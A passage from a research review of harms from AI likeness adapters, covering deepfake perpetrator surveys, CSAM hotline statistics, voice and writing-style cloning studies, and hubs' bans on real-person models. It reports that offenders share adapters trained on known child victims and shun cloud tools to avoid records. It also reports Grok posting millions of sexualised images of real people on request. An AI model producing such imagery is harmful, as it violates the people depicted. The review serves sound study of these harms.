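Unlike interviews with people who are already active, surveys can estimate how common the behaviour is among adults in general. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 1.8% reported making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. In a later survey by Umbach and other colleagues of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, 3.2% had done at least one of these things and 18% had viewed such content (cited in Döring and Le, 2026). The two surveys covered different countries, so the higher figure isn't good evidence of a rise.

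*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the reasons respondents gave in the later survey. People who made the images most often said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, and those who shared them most often called it fun or a joke. Financial gain was a motive for 12% of makers and 20% of sharers, and 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. Nobody told Mink and colleagues that they wanted to do anything like that, perhaps because it is easier to tick a box than to tell an interviewer.

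These percentages come from only about 230 people (3.2% of 7,231). If 1% of all respondents had ticked "yes" carelessly, they would make up nearly a third of that group. Respondents reported sharing images of men (56%) more often than images of women (41%), which seems surprising given the evidence from hubs. That could reflect jokes between male friends, careless answers or both.

The survey also covered sexual deepfakes made with any tool, so many of these respondents may never have used an adapter. Their most common targets were current or former sexual partners, whereas people who posted bounties mostly requested adapters of actors. The survey's figures on motive therefore may not apply to Civitai's users.

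Viewing was much more common among men (29%) than women (8%), and the most common reason was curiosity. *'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) reports how the same 7,231 people judged short fictional cases. They condemned the practice strongly, but less so when the target was a celebrity rather than a partner, or when the maker kept the images private. A typical download from a hub, an adapter of an actress for use at home, meets both conditions. A participant in Mink and colleagues' study similarly defended a friend's sexual images of people he knew, arguing that what people view privately doesn't affect others.

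### Whether closing accounts would work

If a few people were responsible for most requests, a hub could act against them without reviewing everyone else. Ghosh and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient. With $x_i$ as the number of bounties posted by user $i$, and $n$ users in total,

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{i} x_i}$$

A measure of how unevenly requesters post is 0 if everyone posts equally often and approaches 1 if one person posts nearly everything. It was 0.45 for requests for real people, 0.41 for milder bounties and 0.37 for explicit ones. The most active fifth of requesters posted about 56% of the requests for real people, or roughly 181 of the 323.

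The other four fifths posted the remaining 142 requests. Each person posted at least one, so there were at most about 142 people in this group and at most about 36 in the most active fifth. Those 36 would have averaged five requests each. If Civitai had closed every account after its second request for a real person, the 36 could have posted no more than 72 requests instead of 181. The rule would therefore have prevented at least 109 requests, about a third of the total, assuming that Civitai recognised every such request and nobody came back under a new name.

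That is a useful reduction, but most of the requests could still have been posted. Frequent posting is also a poor warning sign by itself, because requests for real people were only slightly more concentrated among a few accounts than other bounties were. Closing accounts looks more promising for uploaders, since half of them posted 96% of Civitai's "Celebrity" models, and thousands of people can download a single model.

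Removing a prolific maker might prevent more than that person's own output. On the anonymous forum that Cui and colleagues studied, 61 named accounts posted 21% of the fake sexual images and videos. Requests surged when the most productive of them opened a new thread, although some requesters may have saved their requests for a thread where they expected an answer. Of the 61, 17 also gave other users technical advice. The forum could do little by closing accounts, because 91% of its posts were anonymous. Civitai can do more, because its uploads and bounties are tied to accounts.

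## Reports of harm from victims, hotlines and courts

Sexual images made with AI harm the people they depict, even when the scene never happened. Hotlines have found adapters trained on particular children, so adapters contribute to this harm. Their share is much harder to work out, because hotlines, surveys and courts mostly record the images and their effects, and seldom the software used to make them.

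### Adapters trained on known victims

The most direct evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK hotline whose analysts can legally search for and assess CSAM. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes offenders sharing LoRAs trained on images of known victims. Analysts found 202 models on one offender forum in December 2025. Some reproduced identified victims of abuse, child actors, influencers or young athletes, while others supplied sexual content without depicting a specific person. IWF doesn't give a number for each kind, so 202 is an upper limit on the likeness adapters found there.

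In 2024, the IWF reported that one offender had shared models of 128 victims, and its analysts believe this person is still active. They have also found free LoRAs trained on images of a survivor, now in her twenties, whose abuse ended in childhood.

Evidence of these files also comes from outside the IWF. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on CSAM adapters that they accessed through authorised bodies. Several of these researchers work at Thorn, a US non-profit that develops child-safety technology.

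These findings prove that the practice exists and that some people do it in bulk. Like counts of models on public hubs, they can't show how many models people keep or exchange privately. Africa and colleagues add that privately shared adapters may have no description, which makes them hard to identify even when found.

### What the hotline totals count

In 2025, IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic CSAM. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. IWF reports this as a 26,385% increase. The percentage is so high largely because the starting number was small, but thousands of additional videos are still a major change. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images for which analysts recorded the child's sex.

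AI material is still a small part of IWF's work. IWF's *Annual Report 2025* gives a total of 311,610 confirmed reports, each of which can cover many images. Even if every AI item had come from a separate report, those reports would make up 2.6% of the total. The true share could be higher, because analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, and they can no longer rely on visible mistakes to identify the rest.

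The American totals are much larger. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports from the public and online companies. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the tipline received 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the 67,000 as reports of AI-generated CSAM, but NCMEC counts any report with a "nexus" to generative AI, which it says can include chats and other activity as well as images.

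NCMEC's breakdown for 2025 shows how much this matters:

| Subject of the report | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, without a text prompt | 145,000+ |
| A link to AI, but too little information to classify | 133,000+ |
| Trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
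| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |

Amazon's reports came from scanning pictures and videos on the public web before using them to train AI models. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society explains that the scanner compared each file with a database of known CSAM. A match would therefore indicate an existing abuse image. Amazon attributes 1,098,047 reports to this scanning and found on human review that 99.6% were false positives, which leaves about 4,400.

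Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total falls to roughly 400,000, which is still six times the 2024 figure and about 2% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that NCMEC received. But the smaller categories in the table add up to only about 330,000, so some 70,000 reports are unaccounted for, and more than 133,000 others have no clear use of AI. Some of the increase may also come from companies getting better at looking for AI misuse. The growth is probably real, but these numbers don't measure how fast the production of AI-generated CSAM has grown.

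None of NCMEC's categories separates adapters from other tools. The tipline is also poorly suited to detecting their use. An online service can report a customer who uploads a photograph and asks for an abusive image, but a program on a home computer sends no reports, so someone who uses an adapter at home will appear in the figures only if a picture later reaches an online service or another person reports it.

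A count of victims would be more informative than a count of reports. NCMEC says it knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025, which is a minimum because it excludes children whom investigators haven't identified. It also says many of the offenders were people in the child's life.

### Effects on the people depicted

Surveys find far more victims than investigators do. IWF cites a study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol, which found that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. A figure that large must be extrapolated from a sample. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a ten-country survey of adults in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. People who didn't know that such images of them existed couldn't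 report them.

The best measurements of harm cover all image-based sexual abuse, including the sharing of real photographs. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a multinational survey, 61.4% of victims reported at least one harm. Annoyance and anger were the most common feelings. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health and twice as likely to say the perpetrator had abused them in other ways. Men were more likely to say they were fine with what had happened or found it funny.

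*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a review co-written by a Thorn researcher, finds that victims of wholly synthetic images still report humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image. According to the review, researchers don't yet know whether AI material causes a distinct pattern of trauma. One teenager whose classmates had used a nudify app, a service that turns a clothed photograph into a fake nude, told a newspaper that the shame and guilt were the same as with a real photograph.

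Other people's reactions to a fake sexual image can harm the victim as much as the image itself, even if nobody believes it is real. A student interviewed for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) faced pressure to leave every student organisation she belonged to after fake sexual images of her spread among her peers. Her mother told her to give up her studies. She wanted legal help but didn't go to the police, because she doubted they could identify the culprits and feared publicity and retaliation.

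There is less evidence about effects on work. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which victims of image-based abuse struggled to concentrate at work or in their studies. That research suggests that abuse disrupts work, but it doesn't measure how often synthetic images lead to job loss. Some people also withdraw before anyone has targeted them. The Children's Commissioner for England heard from girls who posted less online to protect themselves from nudify tools.

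AI has also made sexual extortion easier. An extortionist once had to persuade someone to send an intimate picture, but can now make a fake one from an ordinary photograph. NCMEC has seen offenders do this after a child refused to send a nude image. IWF has received reports from girls who were terrified that an extortionist would show such fakes to their parents or friends. At Report Remove, a UK service for under-18s who want sexual images of themselves taken down, 21% of reports involved images altered with AI or ordinary editing.

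An adapter can add to these harms because the victim may face new images indefinitely. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors of child sexual abuse imagery constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% already had been. If an adapter keeps producing new images of the same person, it could plausibly make that fear worse, but the survey took place long before AI image generators were common and could not test this.

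### Tools that need only one photograph

Nudify apps and general image editors can work from one photograph, with no training. If they give abusers convincing results in seconds, adapters might no longer matter much.

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in posted photographs or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. It generated more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

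Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 of these images with one AI model that detected women and another that detected sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which implies about three million in 11 days. A third analysis, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), counted about 6,700 an hour over one day, or about 161,000 that day. This is fairly close to the 200,000 a day implied by the estimate of 1.8 million.

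The three estimates agree on the scale, but "sexualised" is a broad term. CCDH included people in swimwear, so many of its three million images would be milder than the output of a nudify app. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children comes from 101 images in the sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 CSAM, but meeting CCDH's definition doesn't establish that an image met a legal test for CSAM.

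X limited image generation to paying users on January 8, and the volume dropped sharply. The following week, it said that Grok's public account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled public conversations between February 19 and March 27. Grok produced non-consensual sexualised imagery in about 3% of some 50,000 conversations in which it made an image, so the restrictions hadn't ended the abuse. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 41% or 65%, because it includes only cases where a user explicitly asked for such an image of a real person and Grok complied.

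Private individuals made up 22.7% of the people targeted in that sample, and celebrities made up 23.9%. By contrast, almost all the sexual adapters shared on the forum that Cui and colleagues studied depicted famous people. Schools also report abuse with nudify apps. In one Spanish case, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward, and 11 boys had helped make or circulate the images. A classmate may have only one suitable photograph and no reason to train a model. The objection is therefore largely right for private people targeted by someone they know.

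### What an adapter still adds

IWF analysts report that some newer models can make convincing CSAM of a particular child from one reference image, whereas offenders used to need a LoRA. But offenders were still sharing custom models in December 2025, and one person who trains and shares LoRAs had received more than 3,000 thanks on one forum.

Part of the reason is that these offenders distrust online services. IWF found forum users warning each other against cloud-based tools such as Grok because the provider could keep records and identify them. Some forums banned anyone who tried to use such tools. In January 2026, one offender did post 16 images and claimed to have made them with Grok. IWF couldn't verify the claim, but it judged three of the images illegal.

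Adapters avoid this risk when people run them at home, but so do open-weight editing models that need only one photograph. The comparison therefore has to include three kinds of tool:

| | Adapter at home | Open-weight editor at home | Online editor or nudify service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the person | About 20 to train, none to reuse | One | One |
| Works offline | Yes | Yes | No |
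| Provider can refuse a request | No | No | Yes |
| Provider may hold records | No | No | Yes |
| What users can share to reproduce the likeness | A trained file | A photograph | A photograph |

Offline use and freedom from refusal are advantages of open-weight models in general, so they distinguish an adapter from Grok but not from an image editor running on the same home computer. The difference from Grok still matters for prevention, because X could reduce the number of images within days by changing its own service, while nobody can restrict adapters that people have already downloaded. A provider's ability to refuse requests also helps only if the provider wants to use it, and nudify services exist to fulfil these requests.

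An adapter can depict a person more consistently than an editor working from one photograph, because it can learn from many angles and expressions. The editor has to fill in whatever the photograph doesn't show. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) links fine-tuning to the bulk production of images of the same person. Strangers can also reuse the finished adapter file.

The size of the remaining advantage in consistency is uncertain. IWF offers no side-by-side test, and it quotes an offender who was getting good results without LoRAs. The ability to reuse an adapter may also become less valuable as one-photo editors improve, because a photograph is even easier to share. For now, the continued trade in custom models suggests that some offenders find them worth the effort.

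### Why case records seldom name the tool

A finished picture contains little evidence of how it was made. Its metadata sometimes lists the model, software and LoRAs, but IWF notes that this information is often missing. Wyss and colleagues write that a covert recording may show the perpetrator's home or body, while a synthetic video may reveal nothing about its maker beyond the information in the account used to upload it.

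The best evidence is usually on the suspect's device, where investigators may find the software, the source photographs and copies of the output, but they need a suspect before they can search it. An online service may also hold payment records, uploaded pictures and internet addresses. Using an adapter at home creates no such records, so cases involving online services are more likely to reveal which tool was used than cases involving adapters.

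Criminal charges add to the gap because prosecutors often need to prove what someone possessed or did with an image, which they can do without establishing which program made it. The US Department of Justice's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* reports a jury conviction for receiving and possessing AI-generated images. A recipient may not know how the sender made them. The department's *Charlotte Man Sentenced To 6 ½ Years* reports that a man in North Carolina received 78 months in prison for possessing CSAM, only some of which was AI-generated.

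Even in large cases, harm can be hard to trace to particular tools. The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing non-consensual intimate images, received 15 years in prison. 404 Media reports that investigators found more than 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images, and that the offences included threats of violence against many victims. Tracing that harm would require establishing how the offender made each synthetic image and which images accompanied the threats.

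Some records identify the software used. The US Department of Justice alleged that a man had used Stable Diffusion, a base model, to create thousands of images of children, but it is unclear whether he added an adapter. In a British case from 2024, police said the offender had used a 3D graphics program with an AI function to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images. Prosecutions for AI-generated CSAM therefore cannot all be counted as evidence about LoRAs.

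### Estimating the adapters' share of harm

The missing information puts wide limits on any estimate. Suppose there are $N$ cases, investigators identify the tool in $K$ of them, and $A$ of those $K$ involve an adapter. The true share $p$ then lies somewhere in this range:

$$\frac{A}{N} \le p \le \frac{A + (N-K)}{N}$$

The lower limit assumes that none of the cases where the tool is unknown involved an adapter, and the upper limit assumes that all of them did. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases where investigators identified the tool in ten and found adapters in four of those, the share could be anything from 4% to 94%. An estimate of 40%, or four out of ten, would be justified only if the ten cases resembled the other 90.

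Cases in which the tool was identified probably understate the share involving adapters, because online services leave records that make them easier to identify. Evidence from the Internet Watch Foundation has the opposite bias, because its analysts monitor forums where offenders discuss and exchange custom models. Combining the two sources wouldn't cancel the errors, since nobody knows the size of either one.

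The answer also depends on what is counted. If every image counts equally, Grok's 1.8 million in nine days would outweigh almost anything else. Counting people would give more weight to a schoolchild in a single fake picture, and weighting by severity would give more to a survivor whose likeness offenders keep using. Some images would belong in more than one category, because a person can make a picture with an adapter and then alter it with an editor.

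The evidence supports only a rough judgement, not a credible percentage for all victims. Adapters are probably involved in a minority of cases where someone targets a classmate, colleague or former partner, because other tools are quicker and need only one photo. Adapters probably matter more for celebrities and for victims whose abuse images already circulate, because many strangers want new pictures of the same person and there are enough images to train on.

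Better records would help, but adding a question to a reporting form may not produce them. In October 2023, NCMEC gave companies a way to mark files as AI-generated. By the end of 2025, companies had marked just over 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC staff had identified more than 158,000 in tipline reports. A company that doesn't notice that a picture is synthetic is unlikely to know whether its maker used an adapter. Police who have searched a suspect's computer are much better able to record that.

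## Experiments on imitating a person's voice, movement and writing

Most evidence about likeness adapters comes from still images, and only some of it applies to other media. For writing, fine-tuning a model on an author's work has worked better than asking a general model to imitate that author. For voices, a general model can already make a good copy from a few seconds of speech, so an adapter has less to add. There is little evidence about video model adapters that imitate real people.

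### Copying a voice with and without an adapter

Many speech models can imitate a voice without further training. The user supplies a short recording, and the model reads new text in a similar voice. Companies often call this instant cloning. The alternative is to fine-tune the model on recordings of one speaker, which can produce a LoRA adapter like those for image models.

Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, compared both methods on their company's Turkish speech system. Their adapters needed one to five minutes of speech and about two minutes of training. To score a clone, software converted it and a genuine recording of the same speaker into two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, and calculated their cosine similarity:

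$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Identical lists score 1. Across four speakers, instant clones averaged 0.65 and adapters averaged 0.77. The paper warns against reading much into differences below 0.05, and this gap is more than twice as large. But four speakers is a small sample, and no panel of listeners judged whether the adapters sounded closer. More speech didn't always raise the score. For one speaker, an adapter trained on nearly ten minutes of speech scored 0.68, while one trained on 78 seconds scored 0.72.

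### How often listeners accept a clone

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question about the voices of 100 public figures. Both teams used commercial instant cloning with short samples, and neither fine-tuned a model on anyone's voice.

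| Share of "same person" answers | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different speakers | 11% | 26% |

The figures for Barrington and colleagues are medians across listeners, while those for Tang and Groh are shares of all answers. The two results for clones look far apart, but so do the results for real recordings. Tang and Groh took theirs from separate interviews and podcasts, where the same person can sound quite different. A fairer comparison asks how far a clone gets from "stranger" to "same person":

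$$\frac{\text{clone} - \text{different speakers}}{\text{same speaker} - \text{different speakers}}$$

By this measure, the clones covered 81% of the distance in Barrington and colleagues' experiment and 77% in Tang and Groh's. If a clone can do no better than a second real recording, fine-tuning could add at most about 17 percentage points in one experiment and 10 in the other.

A clone can also fail by sounding artificial. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested instant clones made from about four minutes of speech per person. Fifty listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second group of 50, who also heard synthetic voices that weren't modelled on anyone, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from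 every clip, and these may have been useful clues. But a separate group of 300 listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues also struggled, correctly identifying 61% of clones as AI-generated.

These percentages don't measure how often a fraudulent phone call would succeed. Listeners didn't correctly name the speaker in about 78% of the judgments Tang and Groh collected, whereas someone who gets a call from a supposed relative knows the real voice well. Tang and Groh review earlier research which found that people match familiar voices more accurately. But a person on the phone has no genuine recording to compare with the caller's voice and may not suspect anything.

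At least one well-known case of voice impersonation needed no adapter. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters received a recorded call in which a clone of the US president's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues report that the man who made the recording was paid $150 and used a service that offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

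### Hubs for voice models

People have nevertheless shared trained voice models much as they share image adapters. AI Hub, a server on the chat platform Discord, had more than 500,000 members, who exchanged models of popular musicians' voices, according to TorrentFreak's *Popular “AI Hub” Discord Taken Down Following Copyright Complaints*. In May 2023, the Recording Industry Association of America, a trade group for record labels, began asking Discord to act against the server. Discord at first removed some files and links but left the server up, Complete Music Update (2023) reports. The server was gone by October.

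The complaint was about unlicensed music files that members had shared, and TorrentFreak noted that no court had ruled on whether the voice models themselves infringed copyright. Record labels also pressured Jammable, a site that recreates stars' voices. Their British trade body threatened legal action, and by March 2024 at least one star's voice was no longer on the site, according to Hogg (2024).

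Weights.gg, a social network for creating and sharing AI models, including clones of celebrities' voices, closed on April 1, 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI bought a voice cloning startup famous for celebrity imitations* reports that OpenAI had bought the company, which had about six employees, earlier that year. These cases show that people shared voice models of real people on a large scale, but a count of members can't be compared with Civitai's count of 34,000 likeness adapters.

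A voice model can also be shared as a complete model instead of an adapter. Saygili and colleagues trained a complete model of a single invented voice with 7.6 million weights, about one sixty-fourth as many as their main system. It is small enough to share easily and works without a large base model, although training it took around 1,790 hours of synthetic speech. A hub that looked only for LoRA files could therefore miss some voice models.

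Before training an adapter, the Turkish system checks consent by asking the speaker to read a random sentence aloud and comparing the reading with the uploaded recordings. This kind of check is harder to apply to pictures of a third person. In a test with 13 consenting speakers at the chosen threshold, the check rejected 0.5% of genuine matches and accepted 0.45% of mismatches. The company doesn't require this check for instant clones, where it relies on the user's statement that the speaker agreed.

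### What an adapter could add to video

Hawkins and colleagues counted text-to-image models, so their total doesn't show how many adapters of real people exist for video models. But open-weight video models have become available to people who make sexual deepfakes. Cui and colleagues, whose forum study covered videos as well as pictures, cite Wan, an open model from 2025, including a version that generates the movement between a first and a last frame. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that companies' choices predictably shape how people misuse such models.

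A video model that starts from a picture can copy the face without an adapter, just as a one-photo image editor can. But if someone made that picture with an image adapter, the adapter also contributed to the video. This is the main way the evidence on still images applies to video.

One picture doesn't show how a person moves, so a general model animating it has to invent the walk, gestures and changes of expression. An adapter trained on video clips of the person could learn them. That advantage is plausible, but neither the hub counts nor the forum study measured it. A direct test would show people who know the subject a real clip, an animated photograph and a clip made with an adapter, and ask whether the movement in each looks like that person's.

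Existing viewing experiments mostly test whether people can tell if a video is real. Barrington and colleagues describe mixed results, from barely better than chance for some videos of people talking to at least 80% accuracy for political speeches. Those results don't isolate the effect of an adapter. Accurate movement could matter a great deal in a fake speech by a familiar politician, but a sexual video can humiliate someone as soon as viewers recognise the face.

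### Fine-tuning a model on one author

The clearest comparison between fine-tuning and prompting comes from a study of literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors. Readers then saw one human and one AI passage, without being told which was which, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The readers were 28 people from graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated members of the public.

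In the first stage of the experiment, three general models imitated 50 authors from instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors from that group.

The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. Each pair has exactly one winner, so if readers choose the AI passage with probability $p$, the odds of choosing AI divided by the odds of choosing the human are

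$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 8.16, the trained readers' result for style after fine-tuning, therefore means that they chose the AI passage about 74% of the time. Converting the other results in the same way gives these approximate shares:

| How often readers chose the AI passage | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, for style | 29% | 74% |
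| Trained readers, for quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, for style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, for quality | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning also made the text harder to recognise as machine-written. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost was $81 per author.

These results are strong evidence that fine-tuning improved the imitation, but readers compared the AI passages with those of other imitators, not with the author's own writing. The 74% therefore doesn't mean that they would have mistaken an AI passage for the author's work. The fine-tuning also ran through OpenAI's service, so nobody could download the fine-tuned model and share it on a hub.

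In *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) used LoRA on an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, to imitate 30 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books. They scored the results with six programs that identify a text's author. Their adapter scored 56.5 for similarity of style, compared with 53.4 for a simpler fine-tuning method and 23.9 for prompting GPT-4.

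The six programs' rankings support the finding from human readers, with some reservations. Four of the programs used the researchers' own method, although all six ranked the imitations in the same order. The fine-tuned models also reused more of the authors' wording than GPT-4 did, so some of the apparent similarity may be copying. On a measure of overlap with the training text, GPT-4 scored 4.4, the new adapter 27.1 and the simpler method 40.4. The adapter was also worse at following instructions about what a passage should cover, scoring 68 out of 100, while GPT-4 was almost perfect.

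### Imitating people who aren't published authors

A novelist leaves far more text to learn from than most people do. The lowest cost in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues was $25, including $3 for generating text. At $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words), the remaining $22 paid for about 880,000 tokens of training. Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no link between the amount of text and the quality of the imitation, but they studied whole careers of published work, and the finding may not hold for a few hundred emails.

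Tests on ordinary writers have mostly used prompting, and the results are much weaker. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three product reviews by each of 100 reviewers, chosen for their unusually consistent styles, and asked for a new review in the same style. Software then measured the distance between the new review and the originals, and counted the imitation as successful if it was close enough to pass as the same writer's work.

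Three models never succeeded, and two others succeeded 1.5% and 2.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying the examples. Under each type of prompt, its reviews had about 700 exact sentence matches with the examples, compared with 58 between different reviews by the same human writers.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that examples of a person's writing help a model imitate it. But attribution software can also recognise people by their usual topics, so a high score from it doesn't always mean the model has matched their style. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) found that GPT-4o's imitations did not fool established verification software. But more elaborate attacks with open-source models succeeded up to 78% of the time in an earlier study cited by Gupta and Ishihara.

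None of these prompting experiments included a model fine-tuned on the same ordinary writers. An adapter might do better, as it does for novelists, or it might have too little text to learn from. A colleague reading a two-line message may also accept a much poorer imitation than verification software would.

### Responses to tailored fraud

Experiments on phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to get people to open a link or reveal information, measure people's responses more directly. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants gave 1,436 assessments of AI-written messages with four levels of personalisation. On average, they rated the messages 60 out of 100 for how convincing they were, and they said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases.

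The most personalised messages scored 7.6 points higher than the least personalised ones. The odds that someone would choose to open the link rose by about 28% with each level of personalisation, roughly doubling over the three steps from lowest to highest. The study measured stated intentions, and people may behave differently with their own email.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that a language model wrote using public social media data. Participants found the emails relevant, natural and not very suspicious. On average, they rated them as more realistic than a second group rated a comparison set of phishing emails.

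Both studies used general language models to tailor messages to the recipient. A likeness adapter would instead help imitate the sender, such as a manager whose writing the recipient knows. To measure its effect, researchers would need to send participants the same request in an imitation of the manager's style and in ordinary prose, then compare how many comply with each version.

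## What happened when hubs banned adapters of real people

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 of them. By July, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of these to Hugging Face. Many of the files survived, but ordinary visitors could no longer find most of them by searching for a name. Nobody has published the download figures that would show how much their use fell.

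The bans are natural experiments because some hubs changed their rules while others did not, and no researcher arranged it. The effect of Civitai's ban is hard to isolate because the company lost its card payments in the same week, so either change could have caused a later fall in activity.

### Civitai's rules before the ban

For years, Civitai let users upload adapters of real people and adapters for particular sex acts, but prohibited pictures containing nonconsensual nudity and pornography. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, found that this rule did little to reduce the hub's importance to people who made nonconsensual intimate images (NCII). They downloaded adapters from Civitai, made the pictures elsewhere and posted them on other sites.

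Civitai had more control over its own image generator. 404 Media reported that, after its investigation, Civitai blocked prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. Neither that filter nor the August 2024 ban on bounties for real people stopped anyone from downloading the adapters.

### Payment pressure in April and May 2025

Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025 under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* lists new bans on depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. Adapters of real people stayed on the site, but Civitai made them harder to find and stopped people from earning money from them. Makers can't have lost much in tips, because the likeness models that Hawkins and colleagues counted had received only about $1,500 worth of Buzz in total.

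Civitai added further restrictions in early May, but its payment processor stopped serving it anyway. From May 23, users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

The day before card payments stopped, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) applies the ban to both private individuals and public figures, whether or not the content is explicit. Uploaders would keep access to their own files for a short time.

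Civitai called the removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish that week. It also cited the Take It Down Act and the EU AI Act. The payment partners' requirement was probably the immediate cause, because Civitai tied the deadline to it. The company doesn't seem to have decided that these models were harmful in themselves, since it said in the same announcement that it had often spoken about the value of likeness content.

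### How many models Civitai deleted

The figure of 50,000 in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* comes from research by Wagner and Cetinic. Civitai had about 34,000 likeness models at the start of 2025, and new uploads could explain most of the difference. Uploaders added almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024. At that rate, they would have added nearly 12,000 more by late May, for a total of about 46,000. Faster uploading, or models that never had the "Celebrity" tag, could account for the rest.

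Civitai could probably act quickly because its records already had a flag for models of real people. The flag is likely to be less useful under the ban if it depends on uploaders' declarations. Maiberg doubted that automated systems could recognise models of people who aren't well known. The ban is therefore easier to enforce for celebrities than for private people.

### Where the deleted models went

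Users began saving copies of models in early May, when Civitai first announced that its payment processor wanted changes. By May 27, more than 100 people had joined a Discord server to do this. But Civitai made many models inaccessible sooner than they expected, and one member said the group was unable to back up "many thousands" of them.

In July, Tensor.Art, another site for sharing models and generating images, announced that it was "temporarily" restricting models of celebrities and pornographic content. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art also attributed the decision to payment processors. Hawkins and colleagues did not count models on Tensor.Art, so their study provides no baseline for measuring the restriction's effect.

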